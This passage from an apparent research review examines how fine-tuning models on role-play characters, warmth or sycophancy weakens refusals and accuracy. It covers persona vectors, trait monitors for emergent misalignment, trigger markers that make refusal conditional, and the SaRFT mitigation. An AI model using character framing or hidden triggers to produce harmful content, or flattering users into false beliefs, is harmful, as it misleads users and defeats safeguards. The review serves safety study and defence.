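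Open abuse may also be a small part of the problem with AI companions. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) classed 35.7% of Character.AI's responses to simulated users as harmful. These responses were most common when the character offered support to a user with risky intentions and mirrored the user's feelings, and hostility was much less of a problem than uncritical agreement.

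A builder could test whether training makes a character more abusive or sexual by running two sets of 200 conversations before and after it. In the first set, the user would talk about harmless topics such as recipes, work or the character's life, and the tester would count how often the character becomes abusive or sexual. In the second, the character would already have flirted or made a cruel joke, the user would ask it once to stop, and the tester would count how often it continues over the next ten turns. Published studies lack this before-and-after comparison.

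### Prohibited content

The evidence is strongest for usable instructions for harm. On AdvBench, which is largely about crime and other dangerous acts, Llama-3's refusal rate fell by an average of about 22 points across the ten characters that Zhao and colleagues studied closely. Wei and colleagues found that the character services typically gave unsafe answers to around 80% of questions about illegal activities and security threats. However, some of these answers probably contained no usable instructions, like Gaston's joke about bleach.

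No published study appears to report how often an open-weight model refuses requests for sexual content involving minors before and after role-play training. HEx-PHI and BeaverTails include prompts about child abuse, but Zhao and colleagues pooled them with the other prompts. A builder can't assume that a model will refuse these requests because it has a high overall refusal rate or refuses adult content, so this category needs its own test.

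Sexual content about real people has received even less attention. None of the prompt sets used to test role-play models appears to have a separate score for it, even though a user can easily give a character the name and habits of someone they know.

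## Why training on a character weakens refusal

The simplest explanation for the loss of refusals is forgetting. Persona data rarely contains a refusal, so training on it may overwrite the refusals a model learned earlier, whatever the character is like.

Another possibility is that the model takes on the character's dispositions, meaning stable tendencies that show up whatever the subject. A model trained to talk like a murderer might then be less likely to avoid harm, even when the user asks about tax.

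Training on a character could also weaken refusal by changing how answers begin. A model writes one token at a time, and many refusals start with a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that". If training teaches the model to open every answer with a laugh or a boast, it may be well into the answer before it reaches a natural place to refuse.

These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Characters that should lose most refusals | What else should happen |
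|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | All about equally | Ordinary data does similar damage, and other unpractised skills fade too |
| Disposition | Villains | The character's attitudes spread to unrelated subjects, while general knowledge survives |
| Opening | Those with the most exuberant speech, good or bad | Refusals survive if the character has its own way of declining |

### Forgetting

The Freddy Krueger model lost most of its refusals and the Queen Catherine model apparently lost none, a difference that forgetting alone doesn't explain. Forgetting could still account for some of it, because the model gets a little practice at declining when it plays a queen who dismisses a courtier, but none when it plays a murderer who agrees to everything.

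Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, changing only the answers in the training data. They trained four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports, then trained fresh copies on safe answers to the same questions. When asked about other subjects, the models trained on dangerous answers gave harmful answers 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% for those trained on safe answers.

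The safe answers still changed the models considerably. In Llama and Qwen, they moved the internal measurements the researchers tracked about 70% as far as the dangerous answers did. A model can therefore change substantially without becoming harmful, which is hard to explain if any large enough change makes models less safe. However, the researchers excluded refusals from their scoring, so the experiment measured what the models said when they answered, not how often they refused.

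Forgetting probably still contributes. Ordinary instruction data can lower refusal without any character in it, and a character's dispositions can't explain that.

### Taking on the character's dispositions

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of the disposition explanation. The researchers had GPT-5 answer ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an evil assistant, a sycophantic one, and a hallucinating one that confidently makes things up. They collected 6,000 answers per character in each subject. In one example, a user asks about an ankle that hurts after cold showers. The evil assistant hopes the pain will get worse and recommends ignoring it, the sycophantic one praises the user for being observant, and the hallucinating one diagnoses an invented disease and prescribes enchanted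 copper anklets.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on these answers. As a control, they trained the same models on wrong advice written in an ordinary voice. If bad content alone were enough to make a model harmful, the control models should have become harmful too.

A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored how strongly each model's answers showed a trait. It assigned a probability p_s to every whole score s from 0 to 100, and the trait score was the weighted average

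Σ s·p_s / Σ p_s.

A separate score for harmful intent counted only clear intent to harm or control people, or support for illegal or plainly unethical acts, and excluded rudeness and factual errors. The models trained on wrong advice scored near zero on both evil and harmful intent, while those trained on the evil character scored much higher. The traits also appeared outside the training subject. For example, a model trained only on health questions showed its character when asked about careers or cars. The evil trait appeared less strongly than the other two.

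Su and colleagues also checked whether training had damaged the models' knowledge, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Scores barely changed after training on the evil character but fell after training on wrong advice. General damage therefore can't explain the evil models' behaviour, though a model could still lose its ability to refuse while keeping its subject knowledge.

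The researchers then tested 100 harmful instructions, each in a prompt framed to suit the character. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained usable harmful content.

| Character | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after training | Qwen2.5-14B, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Evil | 1% → 76% | 0% → 81% |
| Sycophantic | 0% → 56% | 0% → 45% |
| Hallucinating | 0% → 72% | 0% → 81% |

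These changes are very large, but the hallucinating character, which bears nobody any ill will, weakened refusal about as much as the evil one. This doesn't fit the simple prediction that villains should weaken it most. The four-point gap between the two on Llama is well within chance for 100 instructions. Perhaps refusal weakens when a character disregards rules in general, including the rule against making things up. Or the models may simply have learned from all three characters to answer every question confidently. The hallucinating models may also have made up some of the instructions they gave, and a judge that only reads the text could easily mistake these for usable ones.

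The table's rows aren't strictly comparable because the prompts differed between characters. The paper also gives no figures on this test for the models trained on wrong advice, which would have shown how much refusal weakened without any character.

Su and colleagues trained models on 500 in-character answers to questions that carried a short marker, and 500 normal answers to the same questions without it. Without the marker, the models refused 92% to 97% of harmful requests. With the marker and a prompt that suited the character, they gave usable harmful content 44% to 95% of the time. The same weights produced both results, so the training had made refusal depend on which character was active rather than erasing it. The normal answers probably helped preserve refusal when the character was not active, and most persona data lacks such answers.

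### Reading a trait from internal activity

If a model can acquire a character's dispositions, it would be useful to detect them before they show in its answers. One method uses persona vectors, which represent traits as directions in a model's internal activity. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, and these numbers carry information about the meaning and manner of what it is writing. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains how to find the part that corresponds to a trait. A language model writes pairs of system prompts, one that brings the trait out and one that suppresses it. The model under study answers questions under both, and the researcher averages its internal activity over each set of answers. The persona vector is the difference,

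v = mean activity with the trait − mean activity without it.

In a toy model whose activity consists of two numbers, flattering answers might average (3, 1) and plain answers (1, 1). The vector is the difference, (2, 0), so flattery depends only on the first number. The researcher measures the trait in a new answer by how far the answer's activity lies along that vector. An answer at (2.8, 5) would look flattering, and one at (1.2, 5) would not.

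Builders can use the same measurement to screen training data. For each example, they compare the activity produced by the character's answer with that produced by the model's own answer to the same question. If Odile Marsh's reply about stale bread lies much further along the "evil" vector than the model's own reply, training on many such replies may push the model in that direction. Builders could then remove the worst examples or inspect them more closely. The comparison can reveal problems that aren't obvious from the words, but it can also flag harmless grumpiness.

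Su and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B showed more evil behaviour after training on data that shifted it further along the evil vector. They acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove the shift caused the behaviour. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on what counts as an individual mind in a language model, describes stronger evidence from earlier work, in which researchers could use persona vectors to control, as well as predict, the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning.

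The vectors also suggest that these dispositions form early in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found them in the open model OLMo-3 after only 0.22% of its pretraining. These early vectors still worked on the finished assistant, because later training had changed how strongly the model expressed the traits without removing the vectors. Role-play training may therefore only need to reactivate a villainous persona that the model learned in pretraining, which would help explain why a small amount of persona data can have such a large effect.

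However, a monitor based on a single vector can raise many false alarms. Nghiem and colleagues saved copies of their models throughout training and tried to tell from the models' internal activity which copies had become harmful. A monitor based on the evil vector missed only 3.7% of the harmful copies, but it also flagged 25.5% of the safe ones. Measuring seven traits together, including honesty, harmlessness and sycophancy, cut these errors to 1.8% and 2.0%. The improved monitor did not transfer reliably, and on a larger Qwen model it missed every harmful copy until the researchers recalibrated it.

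The method sometimes produces no vector. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, could not extract an evil vector from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b in the usual way, because the model refused to write the evil examples. A vector taken from a fine-tuned version of the model worked on the original, so the failure didn't mean that the original lacked the trait.

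Builders can also screen data without looking inside the model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) filtered harmful training examples either by their estimated influence on the trained model or by a score of how harmful they looked. Both methods could substantially raise or lower the resulting misbehaviour. Influence scores worked best on the model that had produced them.

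The effect of a whole dataset is harder to predict. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether leading language models could predict if fine-tuning on a given dataset would make a model worse in a particular way, such as more deceptive or sycophantic. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time on a balanced set of cases, which is about chance. A system built for the task reached 69.7%. It relied mostly on how strongly the data encouraged misbehaviour of any kind, and much less on whether the data matched the fault being predicted, as one would expect if models pick up broad dispositions. When the researchers used the system's signals to remove examples from a real dataset, the trained models usually did better on multiple-choice tests, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

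### How answers begin

Refusal seems to depend on a pattern in a model's internal activity, called the refusal direction, that is strong when the model refuses and weak when it complies. It resembles a persona vector for declining, although later research suggests that refusal involves more than one such pattern. If refusal works this way, a model could recognise that a request is dangerous and still answer, because the pattern that normally leads to a refusal is too weak when the answer begins.

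*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) found that models prompted to play a role still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the signal had faded by the start of the answer. The study did not involve fine-tuning. Something similar may happen there, since the earlier work on Llama models trained on Dolly found that harmfulness remained readable from their internal activity even as they refused less often.

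Some training results also fit the opening explanation. Removing phrases such as "as an AI" from harmless data made a model less safe. Training on the boastful Gaston or the playful Po also weakened refusal, though neither character is as villainous as Freddy Krueger.

But a model can change its tone without refusing less. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small open-weight models on 11 personalities, including sarcastic, casual and poetic ones. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama-3.1-8B flatly refused, and the versions with these three personalities didn't give a source either. The sarcastic one joked about the user becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger and mentioned legal supplements, the casual one replied that it wasn't comfortable helping, and the poetic one wrote about rivers carving stone.

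This is a single example, so it doesn't measure how often the models refuse. The training also differed from the role-play training that Zhao and colleagues studied. It taught each model to prefer a teacher's in-character answers to its own ordinary ones, and it included a KL penalty. Still, the example shows that a model can learn a new way to decline requests at the same time as it learns a new way to open its answers.

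Other evidence suggests that a compliant opening isn't enough to produce a harmful answer. Su and colleagues compared their marked training data with an earlier method that trained models to comply when they saw a trigger. Models trained with the earlier method typically began with something like "Sure, here is" and then gave nothing usable, so their success rate was 0%. The Stephen Hawking model, by contrast, complied without a theatrical opening.

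Tone and disposition may also overlap. Lambert describes work by Lu and colleagues, who extracted vectors for more than 275 kinds of character. The characters differed most in how closely they resembled the model's default assistant, rather than in how good or evil they were. Engineers and analysts were close to the assistant, while tricksters, bards and prophets were far from it. If refusal is mainly a habit of the assistant, training on any theatrical character could weaken it, and training on a cruel one might weaken it further.

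Dispositions best explain the differences between characters, provided that "disposition" covers more than villainy. Forgetting probably causes part of the loss that all characters share, and the refusal plausibly fails at the opening of the answer. A good experiment would train the same model on four invented characters who answer the same questions: a polite poisoner, a boisterous poisoner, a polite nurse and a boisterous nurse. If training on the two poisoners removed the most refusals, morals would matter more than tone. If training on the two boisterous characters did, the case that refusals fail at the opening would be much stronger.

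### The same character set in two ways

A character's morals may be a poor guide to its safety if the model acquires the character through changes to its internal activity. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of giving a model a personality, a system prompt of about 50 words and steering. Steering adds the patterns for the chosen traits to the model's internal activity while it writes, without describing the personality in words.

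The researchers built 24 personalities and a neutral baseline from the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They tested these personalities and the baseline on about 380 harmful prompts in eight subjects, such as medicine, violence and computer security, but none of the subjects was sexual content. They used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, to count the unsafe answers.

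| Model | All 24 personalities, by prompt → by steering | Conscientious and agreeable, by prompt → by steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% → 61.8% | 3.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6% → 10.8% | 12.3% → 11.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% → 9.4% | 7.5% → 23.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% → 3.5% | 6.8% → 1.5% |

On Llama, the organised, kind and cooperative personality was among the safest when a prompt described it, but the most dangerous when the researchers set it by steering. When asked how to plagiarise without getting caught, the prompted version declined, while the steered version called plagiarism "a vital aspect of academic and professional work" and offered a numbered list. On Gemma and both Qwen models, prompting was riskier than steering on average. Qwen3.5-9B was a partial exception, because its conscientious, agreeable personality gave about three times as many unsafe answers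 when steered as when prompted.

To check that steering wasn't simply stronger than prompting, the researchers had a judge rate how strongly each version of three personalities came across in harmless conversation, then chose the steering strength that best matched the prompts overall. The reversal on Llama remained. The match was looser for the conscientious, agreeable personality than for the other two, but the gap between 3.8% and 81.8% is too large for that to be a convincing explanation. Steering also didn't make every personality look worse, since a careless one fell from 41.4% by prompt to 29.5% by steering.

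Li and colleagues suggest that the refusal direction explains part of the result. In Llama, the pattern for conscientiousness points slightly away from refusal, so adding it also weakens refusal. This may be because a diligent assistant finishes the tasks it receives. Neuroticism was the only trait whose pattern pointed towards refusal, and the highly neurotic personality was the safest under steering.

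That account is incomplete even for Llama. Steering towards carelessness should have strengthened refusal, but it produced unsafe answers 29.5% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the neutral baseline. All 24 steered personalities were less safe than that baseline, including the neurotic one at 8.7%. Steering of almost any kind seems to have weakened Llama's refusals, and the choice of trait affected how much.

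The study did not test fine-tuning, so its percentages don't directly measure how a model trained on persona data would behave. They could still be relevant, because *Where is the Mind?* points out that fine-tuning can have much the same effect as steering, which adds a constant pattern to a model's internal activity. Training a model to play a kind character might therefore weaken refusal, even though the same character passes every test when a prompt describes it.

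The evidence from fine-tuning is mixed. The model trained on Queen Catherine, a compassionate character, had a high refusal rate, as the results from prompting would suggest. But training on Cheung and Yang's empathetic conversations weakened refusal while training on their blunt ones did not, which looks more like the result from the steered Llama. Under prompting, the ranking of personalities by risk was fairly similar across all four models. However, no one has yet compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on the same characters, so a builder who tests a character with a prompt can't assume that the trained version will behave the same way.

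## Warmth, agreement and sycophancy

Developers design many companion characters to be kind, so that they comfort users, encourage them and take their side. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tested how training models to be warm affects their accuracy. A revised version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), added a control and reported nearly the same results.

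The researchers changed how the models spoke but kept them as AI assistants rather than giving them characters to play. The results still matter for role-play, because a model playing a kind character needs to speak in much the same way.

### Training models to be warm

The training data came from 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, which contained 3,667 answers. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each answer as the user's closest friend would say it, with instructions to keep every fact. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten answers, training adapters for four open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small and Qwen-2.5-32B) and using OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4o. They tested each model after two passes through the data, when its warmth had mostly levelled off.

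The models were tested on questions with checkable answers, 500 each on general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. Warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. When asked whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina, the warm Mistral-Small answered that many believe he escaped, and cited declassified American documents. In another example, from a summary by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, most models answer that the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack is a hoax, but a warm one called coughing "an interesting response".

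The researchers also added remarks to the questions, some expressing a feeling, such as sadness, and some stating a false belief ("I told them I think the answer is..."). The table shows error rates before and after warm training, calculated from the accuracy figures in the 2025 version.

| Model | Plain question | With sadness | With a false belief | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3% → 29.5% | 28.9% → 41.9% | 33.3% → 38.5% | 33.6% → 48.6% |
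| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.5% → 26.3% | 21.5% → 32.9% | 28.3% → 32.7% | 28.1% → 38.3% |
| Mistral-Small | 17.0% → 32.1% | 18.3% → 27.5% | 24.4% → 37.8% | 25.5% → 39.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 17.3% → 27.0% | 18.4% → 39.3% | 21.1% → 34.3% | 23.2% → 50.7% |
| GPT-4o | 8.2% → 12.2% | 9.3% → 11.6% | 10.6% → 17.4% | 10.8% → 17.7% |
| Average | 18.7% → 25.4% | 19.3% → 30.6% | 23.5% → 32.1% | 24.2% → 38.9% |

The effect of warm training varied widely between models. It barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's error rate on plain questions, but raised it by 15 points on questions where a sad user stated a false belief. Qwen got about half of those questions wrong. The paper's headline figure, a rise of 10 to 30 points, describes the worst combinations of model and question better than it describes the average.

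Across all questions where the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was about 11 points higher than the originals'. Warm models also made more errors when the user stated no belief, so much of this gap isn't sycophancy. A fairer measure of sycophancy is how much the false belief adds to each model's error rate. On questions without an emotional remark, it added 4.9 points in the original models and 6.7 in the warm ones. When the user expressed sadness, it added about 5 points in the originals and 8.3 in the warm models. Warm training therefore made the models somewhat more sycophantic, but its effect on their general accuracy was larger.

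### Was warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the style it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and arithmetic, except that Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also gave shorter answers (734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals), but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0.

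The most informative control used the same conversations but rewrote the answers in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The 2025 version tested this on Qwen and Llama-3.1-70B, and the journal version added GPT-4o. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. On plain questions, cold training cut Llama-3.1-70B's error rate from 21.8% to 14.6%. The warm models' extra errors must therefore have come from something in the warm answers, though the researchers acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth. For example, the cold rewrites kept bullet points and numbered lists, while the warm ones aimed for casual conversation.

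Asking for warmth in a system prompt had weaker and less consistent effects. It cut Llama-3.1-70B's errors on plain questions by 4.4 points, but when users stated false beliefs, it raised errors by as much as 12 points in Llama-3.1-70B and 14 in Qwen.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes the explanation. It compares warm training with other training on the same data, and attributes much of the damage to the ChatGPT conversations, which differ from what the models would normally write. This is hard to reconcile with the cold models, which trained on the same conversations and stayed accurate. The cold rewriting may have brought those conversations closer to the models' usual style.

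The critics also found that using reinforcement learning to reward empathy made a model more empathetic but worse at recalling facts. The effects they found depended on the task, the model and the training method, so a builder can't use the 7-point average to predict the effect on a new companion.

### Did the warm models refuse less?

On AdvBench, the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. This is good evidence that a model can become less truthful without losing its refusals. But to protect refusals, the researchers had sorted the conversations into six types, including refusals, and sampled each type equally. The warm models were therefore trained on friendly refusals, which most persona data lacks.

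Warm training changed how often some models declined ordinary questions. Llama-3.1-70B declined 633 of 14,000 medical prompts (variants of the same 500 questions) before training, 50 after warm training and 710 after cold training. Mistral-Small's refusals rose slightly after warm training, from 60 to 91. These counts come from keyword matching, which would miss refusals in friendlier wording.

Cheung and Yang used the same warm rewriting procedure and concluded that it weakens safety as well as accuracy, but their results are more mixed. On 300 harmful requests, compliance rose from 38% to 52% in SmolLM3-3B and from 40% to 49% in Qwen2.5-7B, but fell from 61% to 36% in Mistral-7B and from 96% to 56% in Llama-3.1-8B. On a second set of harmful prompts, only SmolLM3 got worse. Both sets of results rely on keyword matching.

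The researchers also rewrote both sides of the training conversations so that blunt, sceptical users received warm but calming answers. In all four cases, the resulting models complied with fewer of the 300 requests than the ordinary warm models did, and still sounded warmer than the original models. This suggests that a model can learn to be warm without becoming more compliant, although SmolLM3 and Qwen still complied slightly more often than they had before fine-tuning.

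### One failure or two?

Sycophancy and loss of refusal need separate tests, although the same tendency to please users could cause both. Friendliness alone need not cause either. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) points out that a companion can stay friendly while correcting a fact or turning down a harmful request.

In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) trained three open-weight Qwen3.5 base models on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary instructions. They measured sycophancy on 400 prompts containing, for example, bad plans or faulty reasoning, and refusal on 296 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench. They then repeated the harmful requests with a short plea attached. In one plea, the user told the model that it was the only assistant who really understood them. In another, the user said that being turned away would feel like a betrayal.

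The researchers also tried to make the models less sycophantic without changing the training examples. They found a pattern for sycophancy in each model's internal activity, comparable to a persona vector, and added it throughout training. Because the pattern was already present, training did less to build it into the weights. After the researchers removed it, the models were less sycophantic than those trained normally.

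Reducing sycophancy did not reliably make these models refuse more, which suggests that sycophancy and loss of refusal are not the same failure. At a moderate strength, the method cut the largest model's sycophancy from 86% to 33% of answers, but the model's refusals of plain harmful requests rose only from 237 to 242 out of 296. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43 points, but refusals also fell by 7. Adding randomly chosen patterns sometimes improved refusal just as much as the method did.

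The pleas gave a different result. The last column of the table shows models trained with a stronger version of the pattern.

| Model and type of request | Refused before training | After sycophantic training | With the pattern added during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, plain | 41.9% | 41.9% | 75.7% |
| 2B, with a plea | 65.2% | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| 9B, plain | 87.2% | 78.4% | 76.7% |
| 9B, with a plea | 90.9% | 65.5% | 80.1% |
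| 35B, plain | 88.9% | 80.4% | 85.8% |
| 35B, with a plea | 91.9% | 64.2% | 90.5% |

Before training, all three models refused more often when the user pleaded with them not to, perhaps because such a plea is itself a warning sign. After sycophantic training, the two larger models refused pleading requests far less often than plain ones. Reducing sycophancy restored many of the lost refusals of pleading requests, but had little effect on plain requests except in the smallest model, where refusals rose by 34 points.

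The experiment didn't fully separate sycophancy from the loss of refusals. The examples used to find the sycophancy pattern included some harmful requests, and the pleas combined emotional appeals with a direct instruction not to refuse. The experiment also lacked a comparison model trained on independent answers to the same questions, so some of the lost refusals may be a side effect of fine-tuning. The sycophantic character that Su and colleagues trained also stopped refusing many requests, but the prompts were written to suit that character.

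These are best read as two failures that overlap when the user makes compliance a test of loyalty. Companion characters are especially exposed to this because loyalty is usually part of the role. A builder who tests a companion only with plain harmful requests could miss most of the damage. Wang and colleagues' largest model, for example, lost 8.5 points on plain requests and 27.7 on the same requests with a plea.

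### Authority

Users can also pressure a character by outranking it. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) used prompts, not fine-tuning, to give six models roles from 14 unequal pairs, such as principal and teacher or police captain and lieutenant. In one experiment, one character tried to change the other's mind, and in another, one asked the other for something unsafe. They ran each experiment with the senior character persuading or asking, and again with the junior one doing so.

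| Model | Persuaded by junior → by senior | Complied with unsafe request from junior → from senior |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% → 26.6% | 7.0% → 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% → 30.9% | 8.1% → 11.5% |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% → 24.7% | 6.4% → 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% → 18.5% | 5.8% → 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% → 23.2% | 6.1% → 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% → 18.2% | 5.2% → 7.4% |

Every model gave in more often to the senior character, both in arguments and on unsafe requests. But the models that deferred most in arguments were not the ones that deferred most on unsafe requests. Seniority raised persuasion by 6.4 points in Phi-3-Med but unsafe compliance by only 2.3, while in GPT-4.1 it raised both by 3.7. This also fits the view that agreeing too easily and complying with harmful requests are related but separate.

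The effect on compliance is small, and the evidence for it is fairly weak. Human reviewers agreed with the automatic judge on only about 80% of the conversations they checked, so labelling errors could easily hide or exaggerate a gap of two or three points. The paper also gives two figures for Llama 3.1 70B's compliance with senior characters, 7.9% and 6.9%. Some of the prompts were mild, such as a request for a dirty joke.

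The researchers then described the effect in the prompt and told the models not to show it. GPT-5's unsafe compliance fell to 0.3% or less whoever was asking. Llama 3.1 8B still complied with 5.3% of requests from juniors and 6.8% from seniors, so such an instruction is a poor safeguard for a small open-weight model. A builder whose characters include servants, students or soldiers should test harmful requests with the user playing the character's superior as well as an equal.

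### Sycophancy in characters

For *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) wrote 275 short character descriptions, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and gave them to 13 open-weight models as prompts. Each model filled in a personality questionnaire as the character, which produced an agreeableness score. It then responded in character to 4,950 opinions, each followed by a request for agreement.

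In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often. The correlation was strongest in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.87. Yet in nine models, playing a character made the model less sycophantic on average than it was with no character. Llama's average score fell from 0.36 to 0.05. This may be because a character with views of its own has more reason to disagree than a general assistant does.

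Some of that fall could be an artefact of how the researchers detected agreement. They matched keywords and phrases, which may be less reliable on a pirate's speech than on an assistant's. The prompts also asked about opinions, and agreeing with an opinion isn't necessarily a mistake. The characters were created by prompting, so models fine-tuned to play them might behave differently.

A builder could respond by telling the character to stick to the facts, but this can make it too cold. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models in conversations of several turns. In 390 scenarios the model had to avoid sycophancy, and in 110 it had to give support that the user deserved. A prompt that stressed facts made every model less sycophantic, but it also made them withhold warranted support, often severely. Even without the prompt, Grok 4.6 was both the least sycophantic model and the coldest, failing 26.4%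 of the scenarios that called for support.

Sycophancy also grew as the conversations went on, and 94% of the failures came after the first reply. A companion that corrects a false belief once may still agree with it when the user repeats it.

### A companion who disagrees

Suppose a companion character called Nell runs an all-night café and is fond of her regulars. A user who lives alone tells her that he has had a miserable week and keeps thinking about his father, who died of a heart attack. He adds that he isn't worried about himself, because if his chest hurts in the night he'll cough hard until it passes. His message combines sadness with the false belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. The warm models made the most errors when users expressed both sadness and a false belief.

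A sycophantic Nell would tell him he is sensible to have a plan. A cold one would say that coughing does not treat a heart attack and that he should call an ambulance, which is right but ignores his father and sounds nothing like her. A better answer might be: "What a rotten week, and your dad on your mind as well. Coughing won't stop a heart attack, though, love. If your chest hurts like that, ring for an ambulance straight away, even if it's four in the morning and you feel daft. Keep the phone by the bed tonight. Now, what was he like, your dad?"

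Nell sympathizes with the week and the grief, which are real, but not with the plan. Nell gives the correction early and doesn't soften it with "some people think". A simple check is to delete the affectionate parts and see whether the remaining advice is still correct and complete.

Later he complains that next door's dog keeps him awake, and says that if Nell were really on his side she would tell him what to put in its food. The request is harmful and appeals to her loyalty, so it tests both refusal and sycophancy. She could answer, "I am on your side, and I'm still not helping you poison a dog. You need some sleep, though. Shall we write them a note, a stiff one?" She refuses in her own voice, gives him no usable information, and offers to help with the problem behind the request.

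If he responds by insulting her, Nell doesn't have to stay sweet. She can object and still be kind, as a café owner can tell a rude customer to mind his manners and still pour him a coffee. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* warns that friendliness without limits could make hostile behaviour seem normal and leave users less tolerant of friction with other people.

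## Training for role-play while keeping refusals

Nell's reply about the dog would make a good training example. Adding refusals like hers to the persona data is the simplest way to protect a role-play model, because the training method can stay the same. A builder can also change the training objective so that the model learns a character while staying close to its original behaviour, but then has to decide how strongly to limit changes to that behaviour.

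### Choosing the data

The two Kuaishou models refused more after role-play training. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* describes how the lab built their training dialogues. The lab wrote ten profiles of simulated users who type as people do online, with emojis, fragments and missing punctuation. Before a user's turn, it gave the model playing the user a temporary instruction from a library of behaviours, such as changing the subject, asking about an earlier event or attacking the character's rules. The conversations ran from 5 to 25 turns because a model trained only on 15-turn dialogues had done noticeably worse in long conversations.

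With this method, refusals appear in ordinary conversation and in the character's own voice. In one record, a visitor might ask Odile Marsh, the lighthouse keeper, how to put out a harbour light so that a rival's boat runs aground. She could answer, "Forty years I kept that lamp lit, and you ask me that on my own step. No." In another, the same visitor would ask for a story about the wreckers who used to do this, and she would tell one. Pairs like this show the model which content to refuse, while refusals alone might teach it to decline anything dark.

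Refusals in an assistant's voice seem to help less. Zhao and colleagues tested SafeInstr, which adds a small number of general safety examples to the training set. When they trained all the weights, it raised the average refusal rate by almost 4 points on Llama-3 and 1.4 on Qwen2.5, but lowered it by almost 4 on Gemma-2. With adapters, only Llama-3 improved. Perhaps the models learned to refuse when speaking as an assistant but to answer when speaking as the character. By contrast, Ibrahim and colleagues trained their warm models on refusals written in the same friendly style as the rest of the data, and those models kept their refusals.

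Training on ordinary answers as well as in-character ones also helps. Su and colleagues' models, trained on equal numbers of each, kept most of their refusals when no character was active. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes similar training for an assistant's identity. Half of the identity examples use the model's default system prompt and half use a generic one. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for keeping its identity when users ask hostile questions meant to change it. A role-play developer could use similar questions to train a character to stay within its content limits while letting its name and voice change.

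Prompting a model with a positive persona is a weaker safeguard. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* cites early research in which this gave only limited protection.

A builder can also screen the training data with persona vectors or another risk score. But deleting every suspicious example may keep the model from learning the character, especially a villain such as Freddy Krueger. Zhao and colleagues' method, SaRFT, keeps these examples and limits how much they can change the model.

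### How SaRFT works

SaRFT, short for Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning, begins by scoring every training example with the original model. Zhao and colleagues run the model in three ways: with no system prompt (π_ref), with the character's profile (π_role), and with the profile plus instructions to be flattering, disrespectful and dishonest and to ignore moral and legal limits (π_unsafe). For each question x and the character's answer y, they calculate

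s_role = log [π_role(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

s_unsafe = log [π_unsafe(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

A high score means the prompt makes the answer much more likely. SaRFT flags the example if its unsafe score is higher than its role score.

Suppose an answer has a log-probability of −40 under the original model, −32 with the profile and −30 with the unsafe instructions. The role score is −32 − (−40) = 8, and the unsafe score is −30 − (−40) = 10, so SaRFT flags the example. If the log-probability with the unsafe instructions were −35, the unsafe score would be 5 and SaRFT would not flag it.

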